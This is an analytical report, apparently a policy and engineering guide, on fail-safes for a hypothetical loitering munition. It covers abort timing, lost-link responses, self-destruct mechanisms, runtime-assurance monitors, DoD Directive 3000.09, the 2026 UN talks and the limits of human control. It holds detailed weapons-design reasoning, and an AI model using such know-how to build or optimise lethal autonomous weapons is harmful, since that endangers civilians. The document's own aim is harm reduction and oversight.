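The margin depends on accurate position data. If the munition loses its satellite signals, it has to estimate its position from motion sensors, and the position error e grows for as long as it flies. An area limit therefore needs a second source of position and a rule for what to do when the two sources disagree.

A time limit is easier to build because a clock doesn't need information about the surroundings. The timer should have its own power supply and connections to the motor and the fuze, so that a frozen flight computer cannot extend the mission. Both limits restrict where and when a mistake can happen, but they don't make an attack inside the area more accurate.

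### Abort and the last abort point

With the earlier illustrative figures, the munition passes its last abort point 11 seconds into the dive. The operator has to decide before then, because signals take time to travel. If the video is one second old and the abort command takes another second to arrive, even an operator who reacts instantly can abort only in response to what happens in the first nine seconds of the dive. An on-board monitor has no radio delay, so it can act later than any operator.

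Even after 11 seconds, a fuze that can drain its firing energy within a fraction of a second may prevent the explosion. The munition still hits whatever is below and leaves a damaged warhead there. Draining the energy reduces the harm but doesn't stop the attack, so the last abort point stays the same.

Some loitering munitions on sale already let an operator call off a dive. AeroVironment, an American manufacturer, advertises a "wave-off" feature for its Switchblade. An official deciding whether to approve such a weapon would need to know how often the feature works and how late in a dive it can be used, and an advertisement is not evidence of either.

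The U.S. Department of Defense guide recommends an abort function that puts the system into a safe state, with tests of that transition and a list of the functions it covers. Its example is an abort switch that needs two separate actions in a fixed order, which helps prevent accidental use but takes longer. Two actions make sense for a large aircraft, which might crash after an accidental abort. The invented munition loses only a target if it aborts over empty ground, and its operator has only seconds to act, so a single action seems better.

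### Losing the link

A weapon that loses its radio link can respond in several ways, and each of them creates its own hazard.

| Response | Advantage | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | Gives a brief interruption time to end | Uses battery and keeps the weapon within reach of a jammer |
| Climb | Can restore a signal that hills were blocking | May enter airspace that other aircraft are using |
| Return | Saves a reusable aircraft | Brings an unexploded weapon towards its own troops |
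| Land or come down at a chosen site | Ends the flight at a known place | Needs trustworthy navigation and enough power |
| End the flight at once | Works with little information | The weapon falls on whatever is below |

The designer has to decide how long a silence must last before it counts as a lost link. A very short limit makes the weapon abandon its task at every brief interruption, while a long one leaves it unsupervised. The guide advises developers to set this period in advance and let the weapon distinguish unexpected silence from silence that the commander ordered. It also advises that, during unexpected communications trouble, a weapon should not select and engage targets that an operator had not already selected. Earlier authorisations should expire after a time that suits the mission.

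Old commands are a hazard when the link returns. The guide describes an aircraft that receives an order to fire just before it loses contact, and advises that the aircraft and its weapons default to the planned state once contact resumes. It also recommends that safety-related commands expire after a set time. Otherwise, a fire order held in a radio buffer for two minutes could start an attack on a scene the operator has never seen.

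A lost-link procedure can fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a flight from a base in Maryland. It should have returned to base automatically, but it flew about 23 miles north and entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control through another ground station. The Navy attributed this to a software problem. Losing the link was an ordinary event that the designers had planned for, and the danger came from an untested or faulty response to it.

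### Flight termination

If a missile leaves its course on a test range, a safety officer can destroy it or cut its engine. The equipment for this normally has its own receivers and batteries so that it still works if the missile's main systems fail. RCC 319, the standard that American test ranges share, sets a reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence for this equipment.

Demonstrating the required reliability by testing alone would take 2,995 successful terminations in a row, by the formula used for fuzes. Range engineers rely mainly on duplicate channels and on tests of individual components. Two channels that each work 97 per cent of the time have a combined reliability of 0.9991 if they fail independently.

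This figure doesn't transfer easily to combat. Range staff clear people from the ground below and track the missile with their own radar, so they can end a flight almost anywhere along the permitted path. A commander in war has neither advantage. Test missiles also often carry termination equipment where the operational version has its warhead, so an approving official has to ask whether the weapon that enters service will still carry the safety device that made the trials acceptable.

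### After the weapon comes down

An amended protocol on landmines contains the most precise requirements for making an unused weapon harmless. It is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states also negotiate about autonomous weapons. The United Nations' status record, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), lists 106 parties and an entry into force date of 3 December 1998.

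The text in GICHD's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, an edition from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining, distinguishes three mechanisms:

- **Self-destruction** destroys the munition automatically.
- **Self-neutralisation** makes it inoperable automatically but leaves it in one piece.
- **Self-deactivation** makes it inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, runs out for good.

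For anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, the United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* requires at least 90 per cent of activated mines to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup self-deactivation feature, and no more than one in 1,000 activated mines may still function as a mine after 120 days. If only 90 per cent of mines self-destruct and the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup must work at least 99 per cent of the time to meet the second limit.

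These limits are less strict than they appear. They cover only activated mines, so a mine that fails to activate properly on landing isn't counted. A deactivated mine no longer reacts to a footstep, but it still contains explosive. The numerical limits also don't apply to scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism only "to the extent feasible", with a self-deactivation backup.

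Munitions can fail much more often in the field than in trials. In 2006 the Israeli army fired M85 submunitions, small bomblets with a self-destruct device, into southern Lebanon. M85s are not mines, so the protocol's limits did not apply to them. Trials had suggested that about 1 per cent or fewer would fail. A 2007 study by Norwegian People's Aid, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and the consultancy C. King Associates estimated from strike sites that about 10 per cent had failed. The estimate is uncertain because investigators had to work out how many bomblets had landed at each site, but a tenfold difference is still a good reason to distrust a self-destruct rate from a test range.

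The invented munition isn't a mine, and the protocol sets no limit for it. If it met the 10 per cent standard anyway, and 50 of 200 flights ended without an attack, up to five munitions would fail to destroy themselves. Draining their firing energy would make them less dangerous, but somebody would still have to find and remove the explosive.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Each device described so far can stop a weapon, but something has to decide when to use it. *Runtime assurance* gives that decision to a simple monitor that engineers can verify. A complex controller, which may include machine learning, flies the weapon most of the time. The monitor tracks a few measurable quantities and switches control to a simple, verified controller when the complex one is about to take the weapon outside its permitted bounds. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed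 an influential version, called Simplex, in the 1990s.

The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still keep the munition inside the boundary. It must therefore calculate how far the munition could travel before the next check and how much room the simple controller would need after that. The margin around the search area is an example of this calculation in one dimension. The same reasoning applies to altitude, battery reserve and the last abort point.

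The standard ASTM F3269 applies this method to uncrewed aircraft. The U.S. Department of Defense guide describes the 2017 edition as using a trusted safety monitor and one or more predictable recovery functions to keep an untrusted complex function within bounds. Engineers then need rigorous evidence for the monitor and the recovery functions, while the complex function can remain largely a black box.

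Since 2014 the US Air Force's F-16 has had an automatic ground collision avoidance system that works on a similar principle. It predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a terrain map and pulls the aircraft up at the last moment if the pilot does not. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots. This is strong evidence for the method where the danger is easy to define, as it is here because the ground is mapped and doesn't move.

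Nobody has an equivalent map of civilians. A monitor can verify that the munition is inside its area, has enough battery and is flying at the right speed, because each is a number with a limit. It cannot check in this way that the vehicle below is not a bus, and a program good enough to judge that would probably be as complex as the one under supervision. Runtime assurance can therefore guarantee far more about where a weapon flies than about what it attacks. Crude limits help a little. For example, the monitor could forbid an attack on anything longer than an armoured vehicle, or outside a particular road. Beyond such limits, it depends on an anomaly detector, which cannot offer the same certainty.

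### States, modes and checkpoints in the 2021 precepts

The American guide organises its advice around states and modes. A *state* is a condition of the system as its designers see it, such as "weapon armed". A *mode* is what the users are doing with the system, such as maintenance, transit or attack. The system can be in only one state at a time. A state that is safe in one mode may be dangerous in another, so developers have to examine every combination and the transitions between them.

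Under the guide's main requirements, the weapon should start in a safe state and return to one if it detects a serious failure. It should reject commands that are invalid in its current state, and normally verify that it is safe before changing mode. It may change immediately if the new mode is safer, which matters during an abort. Anything the software learns in service must not affect safety functions until engineers have validated it.

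The guide defines "safe state" in two ways. The main text calls a state safe if its risk is acceptable for the mode and environment, and gives "weapons armed" during an attack as an example. The glossary defines a safe state as one in which the system can do no harm to people or other entities. An armed munition in a dive can meet the first definition but never the second. Only the first is workable for a weapon in flight, but it requires someone to decide what risk is acceptable. A developer who writes only "returns to a safe state" in a specification has left that decision open.

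The guide also coins the term *deterministic checkpoint* for a point at which an operator or a piece of software reviews what the autonomous software plans to do next. The reviewer can approve the plan, intervene or choose another action. Engineers can verify that reviewing software gives the same answer to the same inputs, but a human operator is not deterministic. A safety argument therefore has to make clear whether it relies on review by software or by a person.

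For the invented munition, sensible checkpoints would be at launch, on entry to the search area, just before the dive and several times before the last abort point. At each one, the monitor would check the position, the time remaining, the condition of the link and whether the fuze was charged when it should not be.

The guide's precepts are advisory, and developers may depart from one if they document the reason and the official responsible for accepting the risk approves. That flexibility suits a guide covering everything from ground robots to aircraft, but it means compliance is not in itself evidence that a particular fallback works.

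### Safe states that failed

On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon twin 35 mm anti-aircraft gun swung out of position during a live-fire exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa and fired on nearby soldiers, killing nine and wounding more than a dozen. A military inquiry blamed a mechanical failure in which a small pin sheared, according to findings the defence minister presented in January 2008. The public findings do not show that software selected the soldiers as targets. Early press reports had suggested a computer fault, and writers still cite the accident as an example of a robot weapon out of control.

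Early accounts also described a jam before the gun opened fire. If they were right, soldiers were close to a loaded gun they believed was out of action. The 2021 guide's rule for this situation is to treat a system as unsafe until somebody has verified it is safe. The guide also recommends physical or software stops that keep a gun from pointing where it must never fire. A physical stop protects better against a broken part, provided the same break cannot disable the stop.

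More recently, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen of the US Navy's uncrewed boats had rejected their inputs during an exercise off California that May. They idled, as their fail-safe required, and became obstacles to the other vessels. In August, Reuters had reported two other mishaps in the Navy's trials. In one, a boat stalled and another hit it and ran over its deck. In the other, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water.

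Video confirms the collision. The causes are less certain. The reports describe a mixture of software failures and human error, but they relied largely on internal documents and unnamed people, and neither included a full official finding. Nobody fired a weapon in these incidents, so they provide no evidence about target selection, but they do show what can go wrong when stopping is the fallback. An idle boat is fairly safe on an empty sea, but not in the path of a fast-moving boat. In the 2021 guide's example of a poor safe state, an uncrewed boat's steering cable snapped, and the boat entered its preset response and spun until it ran out of fuel. The guide suggests a remote shut-off switch as an alternative.

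### The fallback written out for the munition

The invented munition needs a separate response to each of four events. The times and distances below are illustrative. In each case, the munition first blocks any new attack and drains the firing circuit if it is charged.

| Event | While searching | During a dive, before the last abort point |
|---|---|---|
| **Lost link:** no valid message for 10 seconds, or for 1 second in a dive | Climb and circle for up to two minutes, then fly to empty ground. If the link returns, wait for the operator to renew permission | Pull out, then follow the search procedure |
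| **Failed navigation:** position sources disagree by more than 200 metres, or satellite signals disappear | Fly at once to the nearest empty ground, using the last trusted position and the motion sensors | Pull out, then do the same |
| **Unrecognised scene:** the anomaly detector flags the camera image | Leave that part of the area, alert the operator and try one other part. End the mission if the flag returns | Pull out and do not attack that vehicle again |
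| **Expired time:** 27 minutes after launch | Fly to empty ground. At 30 minutes the separate timer cuts the motor and disables the fuze | The munition starts no dive after 26 minutes 45 seconds, so none is under way |

The time limit for a lost link has to be shorter in a dive. If the link fails two seconds into the dive, a 10-second limit would expire 12 seconds into the dive, one second after the last abort point. With a 1-second limit, the munition can still pull out.

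Waiting is useful after a lost link because the signal may return, but after a navigation failure it lets the position error grow. If the error starts at 50 metres and grows by one metre per second, a three-minute flight to empty ground ends with an error of 230 metres. Circling for two minutes first would increase it to 350 metres. The chosen site has to be empty for at least the distance of the final error around the aim point. Jamming may disrupt the radio link and satellite navigation together, so the munition needs an order of priority. Failed navigation should override the two-minute wait, and the timer should override everything else.

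The weapon makes a second attempt after flagging an unrecognised scene because the cause may be local, such as smoke over one field. If it flags the scene again several kilometres away, the camera may have failed or the whole area may be outside the operating envelope. More attempts would then give the recognition software more chances to make a mistake.

Once the munition has landed, the right way to disable it depends on how reliable its position estimate is. If navigation is working and the operator or a prior survey has confirmed that the site is empty, it can self-destruct. After a navigation failure, it may have landed beside a house, where an explosion could kill the people the fallback was meant to protect. In that case it should neutralise its fuze, keep the warhead intact and transmit its estimated position if the link allows. This departs from the guide, which advises against neutralisation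 that leaves unexploded ordnance behind. But near houses, leaving the warhead for a disposal team is the smaller risk, as long as the army records the site and sends a team.

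## What rules on human control require of the design

A fallback can work as its engineers intended and still break the rules on human control. The main rules for American weapons are in the 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The directive is department policy, so the department can rewrite it without Congress.

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons contains no general human-in-the-loop rule, although many people believe it requires a person to approve every attack. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the policy's 2023 revision, says he was "simply wrong". The revision did not add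 such a rule, and it sets out how officials may approve weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention.

### Judgement over the use of force

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't define "appropriate" or "human judgment". American diplomats have explained at the United Nations that the right level depends on the weapon, the mission and the setting. The Congressional Research Service reads the phrase as broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not necessarily manual control of it.

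The 2023 revision left the phrase unchanged. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original directive in 2012, describes the phrase as a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations. He also points out that the revision softened a neighbouring requirement. Testing and training once had to "ensure" that the weapon would behave as intended, and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will.

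The requirement covers commanders as well as operators, so people can exercise the judgement before launch. For the invented munition, the commander decides whether to attack armoured vehicles in this area, during these 30 minutes, with these people living nearby. This places demands on the design even if the munition carries no radio, because the commander needs to know how often the recognition software confuses a bus with an armoured vehicle and where the munition will come down if it aborts.

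The word "appropriate" is so loose that almost any developer can claim to comply. The wording is defensible in a policy that covers every kind of weapon, because a fixed level of human involvement could hardly suit both a ship's gun with seconds to respond and a munition with half an hour. But engineers can't test a design against it, so the developer should list each decision in an attack, who makes it, when, and with what information. For the munition, the commander chooses the area and the class of target, the software picks the individual vehicle, and the operator can stop the attack while the link holds. An approving official can then judge whether this division of decisions is acceptable.

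### Staying within the intended time and area

The directive also requires sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that the commander and operator intend. If a weapon cannot stay within those constraints, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator before continuing. This is the directive's closest equivalent to a required fallback. If the weapon has also lost its link to the operator, it cannot obtain that input, so it must end the engagement.

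The limit on area was new in 2023. According to Scharre, the earlier version of the directive limited only time, and the new wording means the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the directive sets no maximum, so a week-long search of 10,000 square kilometres would also count as bounded, even though no commander could foresee what the weapon would encounter.

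The "other constraints" are harder to build into a weapon, because it can respond only to conditions it can measure. If the commander wants attacks only in daylight, a light sensor is enough. Limiting attacks to times when no refugees are on the road requires either an operator watching live video or an anomaly detector that reliably recognises refugees as outside the weapon's operating envelope. Otherwise, the weapon can breach the commander's intention while staying within its area. The developer should match every limit a commander is likely to set to a sensor or a person, and commanders need to know which limits have neither.

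The directive doesn't define "engagement", so its rule on time could cover the whole mission, if an engagement starts with the search, or only about the last 15 seconds of the munition's flight, if it starts with the dive. The munition isn't allowed to start a dive after 26 minutes 45 seconds, which satisfies the rule on either reading.

### The old rule on lost links

The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons required developers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms so that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapons would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. Lawfare, a website on national security law, reproduces the rule in full.

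The 2023 version has no such sentence and keeps the rule only indirectly. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Such a weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to function as an autonomous weapon. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when its link fails has such a mode, so it counts as autonomous. The directive does not forbid that drone, but its developer can no longer avoid senior review by presenting it as semi-autonomous.

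The two versions also treat faults differently. The 2012 sentence imposed a duty on the designer, while the 2023 definition depends on what somebody intends the weapon to do. If a software error makes a drone pick a new target after it loses contact, nobody intended that mode, so the definition doesn't cover it. The general duty to minimise failures still applies, but it is much less specific. Developers would do well to keep the 2012 sentence as an internal requirement, because engineers can easily test it by cutting the link in every phase of a mission and checking that the weapon never engages a new target.

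Neither version stops a semi-autonomous weapon from attacking a target that an operator selected before the link failed. But it can be hard to confirm that the weapon is still attacking the same target. Suppose an operator selects one armoured vehicle and the munition then loses both its link and its view of the vehicle. At 40 km/h, the vehicle could be anywhere within about 670 metres after one minute (an area of 1.4 square kilometres) and within 2 km after three minutes (12.6 square kilometres). If the munition then attacks a similar vehicle in that area, it is effectively choosing the target itself. The operator's selection should therefore expire soon after the munition loses track of the vehicle.

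### Controls, displays and training

The directive requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate the system's functions. It refers to "functions" in the plural, and a good design gives operators separate controls for them. The munition's operator should be able to switch off target selection without ending the flight, since holding fire and choosing where to land are separate decisions.

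The directive sets a stricter standard for an *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon, its term for one with a human on the loop. The weapon's design must let operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even when the weapon has failed. A stop command doesn't meet this standard if it runs on a flight computer that may itself have failed, or if it arrives after the last abort point.

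Remote supervision adds another weakness. Scharre explains that the 2012 version exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review only if people were on site, where they could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 version dropped that condition, so staff can now supervise an exempt weapon remotely over a network. A network fault may leave them unable to monitor the weapon or stop it, so the developer has to decide in advance how much it may do without them.

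It is less clear whether every autonomous weapon needs a stop control. The directive incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which requires the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. It doesn't specify who must do this, or whether it has to be possible in flight. For a munition without a radio, an on-board monitor could arguably meet the principle if it is independent of the software it watches. Otherwise, the monitor may share the fault it is meant to detect.

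Displays must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the weapon will perform itself. The label "will dive on armoured vehicles unless stopped" is clearer than "attack mode", which leaves the operator unsure whether the munition will wait for permission. The directive also requires transparent feedback on the weapon's status. If the link fails, the picture can freeze but still look live, so the display should show the age of the latest image and the time left before the last abort point.

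The 2023 version added that relevant personnel must be able to understand, audit and explain the weapon's technologies and data sources. Scharre links this to the spread of deep learning, machine learning based on large neural networks, whose workings are often hard to explain. In practice, the munition should record its images, its classifications and every command it receives, and transmit the record during flight because the munition may be destroyed.

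The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgement. They must also keep reviewing training and doctrine, so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits in realistic conditions, including enemy action. For the munition's operators, that means practising with delayed video and lost links.

### A revision overdue since September

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum also known as NSPM-11, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, a deadline that passed on 3 September. According to RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet relaying *The Washington Post*, the Pentagon was rewriting the directive but had not issued a new version by the end of that month. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*,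 dated 2 December, reports several deadlines for the military's new drone organisation but mentions no revised directive. Developers therefore still have to work to the 2023 version, though a replacement could arrive midway through a project.

NSPM-11 gives few clues to the new wording. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but it does not use the phrase "human judgment". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can monitor the hypothetical munition from the ground once its link has failed, so on a strict reading it would have to end its mission then. On a looser reading, an on-board monitor would be enough. The memorandum does not settle which reading is right, and the choice would affect the fallback more than any other question a revision might address.

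The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. The power to abort a weapon's operation must therefore belong to the armed forces, and the manufacturer cannot keep its own remote off switch, even as a safety measure.

### What the targeting doctrine adds

The April 2026 targeting doctrine considers AI that initiates actions under human monitoring. According to NDTV, it adds that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

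The Pentagon's statement that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions does not directly contradict this, because it is about the present and the doctrine passage is about the future. The word "critical" also leaves room for decisions that nobody has to approve. The Pentagon's claim in the same statement that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets is harder to defend. Scharre names the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot as defences with modes of varying autonomy, and the directive's exemptions cover defensive weapons that select and engage targets under supervision. The claim is consistent with this only if "AI" excludes older, rule-based software. That distinction hardly matters for safety, because a person has the same few seconds to intervene whichever kind of software selected the target.

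The doctrine describes a possible direction, and a press statement can't add a human-in-the-loop rule to a directive that lacks one, so a developer should not treat either as a design requirement.

### British policy

Britain also leaves open when a person must be involved. In a 2022 policy paper, the Ministry of Defence required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It said this could mean real-time supervision, or control through limits set on the weapon's operation beforehand. The second option would allow the invented munition to fly without a link, provided its limits were tight enough.

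JSP 936, the ministry's internal rulebook on dependable AI, followed in November 2024. It turns the ministry's ethical principles for AI into duties for project teams and makes named senior officers responsible for seeing that teams carry them out. Teams must justify the human role they choose, but the rulebook does not prescribe one role for every weapon.

British policy may be changing. 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian news item about the American doctrine, mentions in one line a *Financial Times* report that Britain may allow AI to choose targets in war. This is weak, third-hand evidence of something the government might do, and it does not justify changing a design.

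### The United Nations text of September 2026

At the United Nations, a group of government experts spent three years writing a non-binding "set of elements" for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The group worked under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also contains the mines protocol. It adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks at a later meeting.

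ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July draft, which would have prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The draft also contained specific measures for human judgement and control, and required testing in realistic and varied environments. Paragraph 39(c) called for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. A draft from the previous December, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), would also have directed states not to make or acquire weapons that nobody can use lawfully, except in small numbers for training and developing countermeasures.

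Some of this apparently disappeared on the last day. According to RTVI's summary of the *Post*'s report, American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours removing three things:

- the requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way;
- a duty to take ethical considerations into account;
- a provision that a person must verify targets selected by AI before a strike.

The *Post* relied on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks. The American and Russian foreign ministries and the United Nations did not respond to its questions. The ICRC's paper, written before the final session, independently confirms that predictability and reliability were in the July draft. It doesn't mention a clause on verifying AI-selected targets, so the evidence that such a clause was deleted is weaker.

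Some references to human control survived the deletions. In a machine-made United Nations transcript of a session held hours before adoption, Türkiye mentions references to "control and human judgment" throughout the text. It accepted them on the understanding that they create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase. That reading allows a munition to operate without a communications link, within limits that a person authorised earlier.

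If the deletions were as the *Post* describes, they matter more to engineers than to lawyers. Existing law already prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit, and a commander cannot limit the effects of a weapon that behaves unpredictably. But the requirement that weapons be "adequately predictable and reliable" would have given developers something to demonstrate before fielding them. The *Post* also noted that the deleted provisions resemble parts of the current American directive, which requires AI in weapons to be reliable and its users to exercise human judgement. So the United States appears to have opposed requirements in Geneva similar to those it imposes on itself. A government can have reasons for this, such as keeping the freedom to change its own policy, but avoiding cost to developers is not one of them while the directive remains in force.

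In the same transcript, the chair explains which weapons the text covers, making the same distinction as the American definition between a particular formation and a class of target. But the chair also states that the description depends on what a weapon is *capable* of, regardless of its intended purpose, which makes it broader than the American one. On the chair's reading, the description would cover a munition with a working autonomous mode, even if an army kept that mode switched off and intended to use the munition only against selected targets. A developer who wants to stay outside the description would have to leave the capability out.

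### The ICRC's proposed limits

The ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted two additions. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that can be triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to *military objectives by nature*, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars.

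The first proposal rests on how hard it is to tell which people are lawful targets. A wounded or surrendering soldier looks much like one who is fighting, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon could attack people autonomously without a significant risk of breaking the law. It also fears that police forces, armed groups or criminals would acquire such weapons. The American directive is less strict. Supervised defensive weapons can skip senior review only if they target equipment, but officials may still approve other weapons that target people.

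The second proposal deals with objects whose status can change. A civilian bus may become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, and is protected again once they get off. The munition might photograph the bus while the soldiers are aboard and hit it after they have left. A tank remains a military object throughout. If the target list were limited to tanks, the software could still mistake a bus for one, but a correctly identified target would still be a military object when the munition hit it.

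This restriction has a military disadvantage, because autonomous weapons could not attack an enemy who moves troops in ordinary lorries, and an army would need a person to choose those targets. The disadvantage is small for the invented munition, because its operating envelope already contains only armoured vehicles. Its developer could adopt both of the ICRC's limits now by removing every other target class from the software before fielding. Removing the classes is safer than disabling them in a menu, since a hurried operator or a faulty update can turn a disabled class back on.

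### Why states disagree about a treaty

The two-year mandate from the November 2026 review conference also lets the experts recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

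Many countries support a treaty, but the convention works by consensus, so an objection from any one of its 128 parties can block a new measure. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries favour binding rules and names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text.

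The American and Russian governments argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The United States has added, in its papers at the talks, that autonomy can make attacks more precise and spare civilians. Russia has argued that each state should decide how its forces control their weapons. President Trump has objected more broadly, telling the United Nations in September that his country completely rejects any global scheme to control AI, according to RTVI.

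Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, calls for a treaty and warns of unlawful killings, biased algorithms and a loss of accountability. It also argues that rules are harder to agree once armies depend on the weapons. The organisations accuse some states of using the consensus rule to block progress.

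Opponents of a treaty are right that existing law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks. But that law mostly governs the attack and leaves basic design questions open, such as whether someone must be able to intervene after launch. A treaty could settle these questions, and inspectors could in principle check a design before anyone uses it. They would struggle to verify compliance, however, because a software update can add a target class or an autonomous mode without changing the hardware. This is a reason not to rely on a treaty alone, but it doesn't weaken the case for clear rules. Developers will have to work without a treaty until at least 2028.

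### Three readings of human control

These rules and proposals support three readings of human control. The strictest requires a person to approve each target, as the clause reportedly deleted in Geneva would have done. The second requires a person to supervise the weapon and be able to veto an attack, as with an operator-supervised weapon under the American directive. The loosest lets the weapon work alone within limits that people set beforehand. British policy, Türkiye's statement and the American directive are all compatible with the loosest reading.

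To veto an attack, an operator needs enough warning as well as a working link to the munition. Suppose, for illustration, that the operator takes 15 seconds to recognise a mistake and press the abort button, and that the signals add 2 seconds. The munition reaches its last abort point 11 seconds into the dive, so it must alert the operator at least 6 seconds before the dive begins for the abort command to arrive in time.

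| Reading | Link | Display | Time | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Approve each target** | Two-way link for every approval, with images clear enough to identify the target | The proposed target, its surroundings and the age of the image | The weapon waits for as long as the person needs | Start no new attack; finish an approved one only while still tracking the same target |
| **Supervise with a veto** | Continuous two-way link with little delay, up to the last abort point | The next target, what the weapon will do unless stopped, and the time left to stop it | Warning long enough for signal delay, recognition and the abort command | Break off any attack that can still be stopped, and start no other; silence is not consent |
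| **Set limits beforehand** | None needed after launch | A planning display with the area, duration, target class, likely civilian presence and known error rates | Enough time before launch to judge the whole mission | Continue only while every limit is verifiably met; otherwise end the mission |

If the munition loses its link, it climbs, circles and then flies to empty ground. This fallback satisfies all three readings. It is stricter than the 2023 directive requires, because officials could approve a munition that continues to attack within its limits after losing contact. The disadvantage for the army is that the munition breaks off its attack whenever an enemy jams the link.

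A commander could reduce that drawback by combining two of the readings. Before launch, the commander might mark 20 of the 100 square kilometres, such as an empty stretch of farmland with no road through it, where the munition is allowed to continue for ten minutes without a link. Everywhere else, it would break off. This works only if the farmland is still empty when the link fails, so the commander would need a recent survey, and the permission should lapse when the survey becomes too old to trust.

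## Whether a person can serve as the fallback

Two of the three readings of human control depend on a person noticing a wrong attack and stopping it. A developer can give that person a radio link, a display and an abort button, but cannot guarantee that they will use it well. Air defence crews have made such decisions in combat, and official inquiries into their mistakes provide the most direct evidence of how well people make them.

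### The argument for a human fail-safe

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) judges a weapon by its *damage potential*, the harm it could do between when it starts to fail and when somebody corrects it. If a weapon must wait for approval before each attack, its operator can stop it after the first bad one. An unsupervised weapon with the same fault could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and so could every other weapon running the same software.

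Scharre accepts that an operator may not realise anything is wrong until the weapon has failed, and values the operator mainly for limiting the damage after that. This protection is less useful for the invented loitering munition, which has only one warhead. After it hits a bus, its operator can recall the other munitions in the air and ground the rest, but this comes too late to protect the people on the bus.

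Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a 2019 working paper, expect more of the operator. They want human control to prevent breaches of the law of armed conflict, a role they later called the "fail-safe actor". They argue that machine-learning software can make strange mistakes that a person would easily spot. Their scheme has five levels of control:

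1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses one.
3. Software selects the target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects and attacks the target, but a person can abort.
5. Software selects and attacks the target alone, within goals that people set beforehand.

By default, they want a person to choose the target, with or without suggestions from software. A person's approval of the software's choice can be enough if planners already know where the targets are, and the power to veto that choice can be enough for a weapon that defends an occupied site or vehicle. They rule out software that works alone, and they want more human control over weapons that loiter, because loitering makes a weapon less predictable. The invented munition would not meet their requirements, because it chooses its own vehicle to attack and leaves the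 operator only a veto.

The argument for a human fallback works only if the operator and the software make different mistakes. Scharre's best example meets that condition. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought it absurd that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, as the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. His doubt came from his view of how the United States would attack, which didn't depend on the faulty system. But his instructions required him to report an attack, and a designer can't count on every officer to disobey them.

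### The Patriot shootings of 2003

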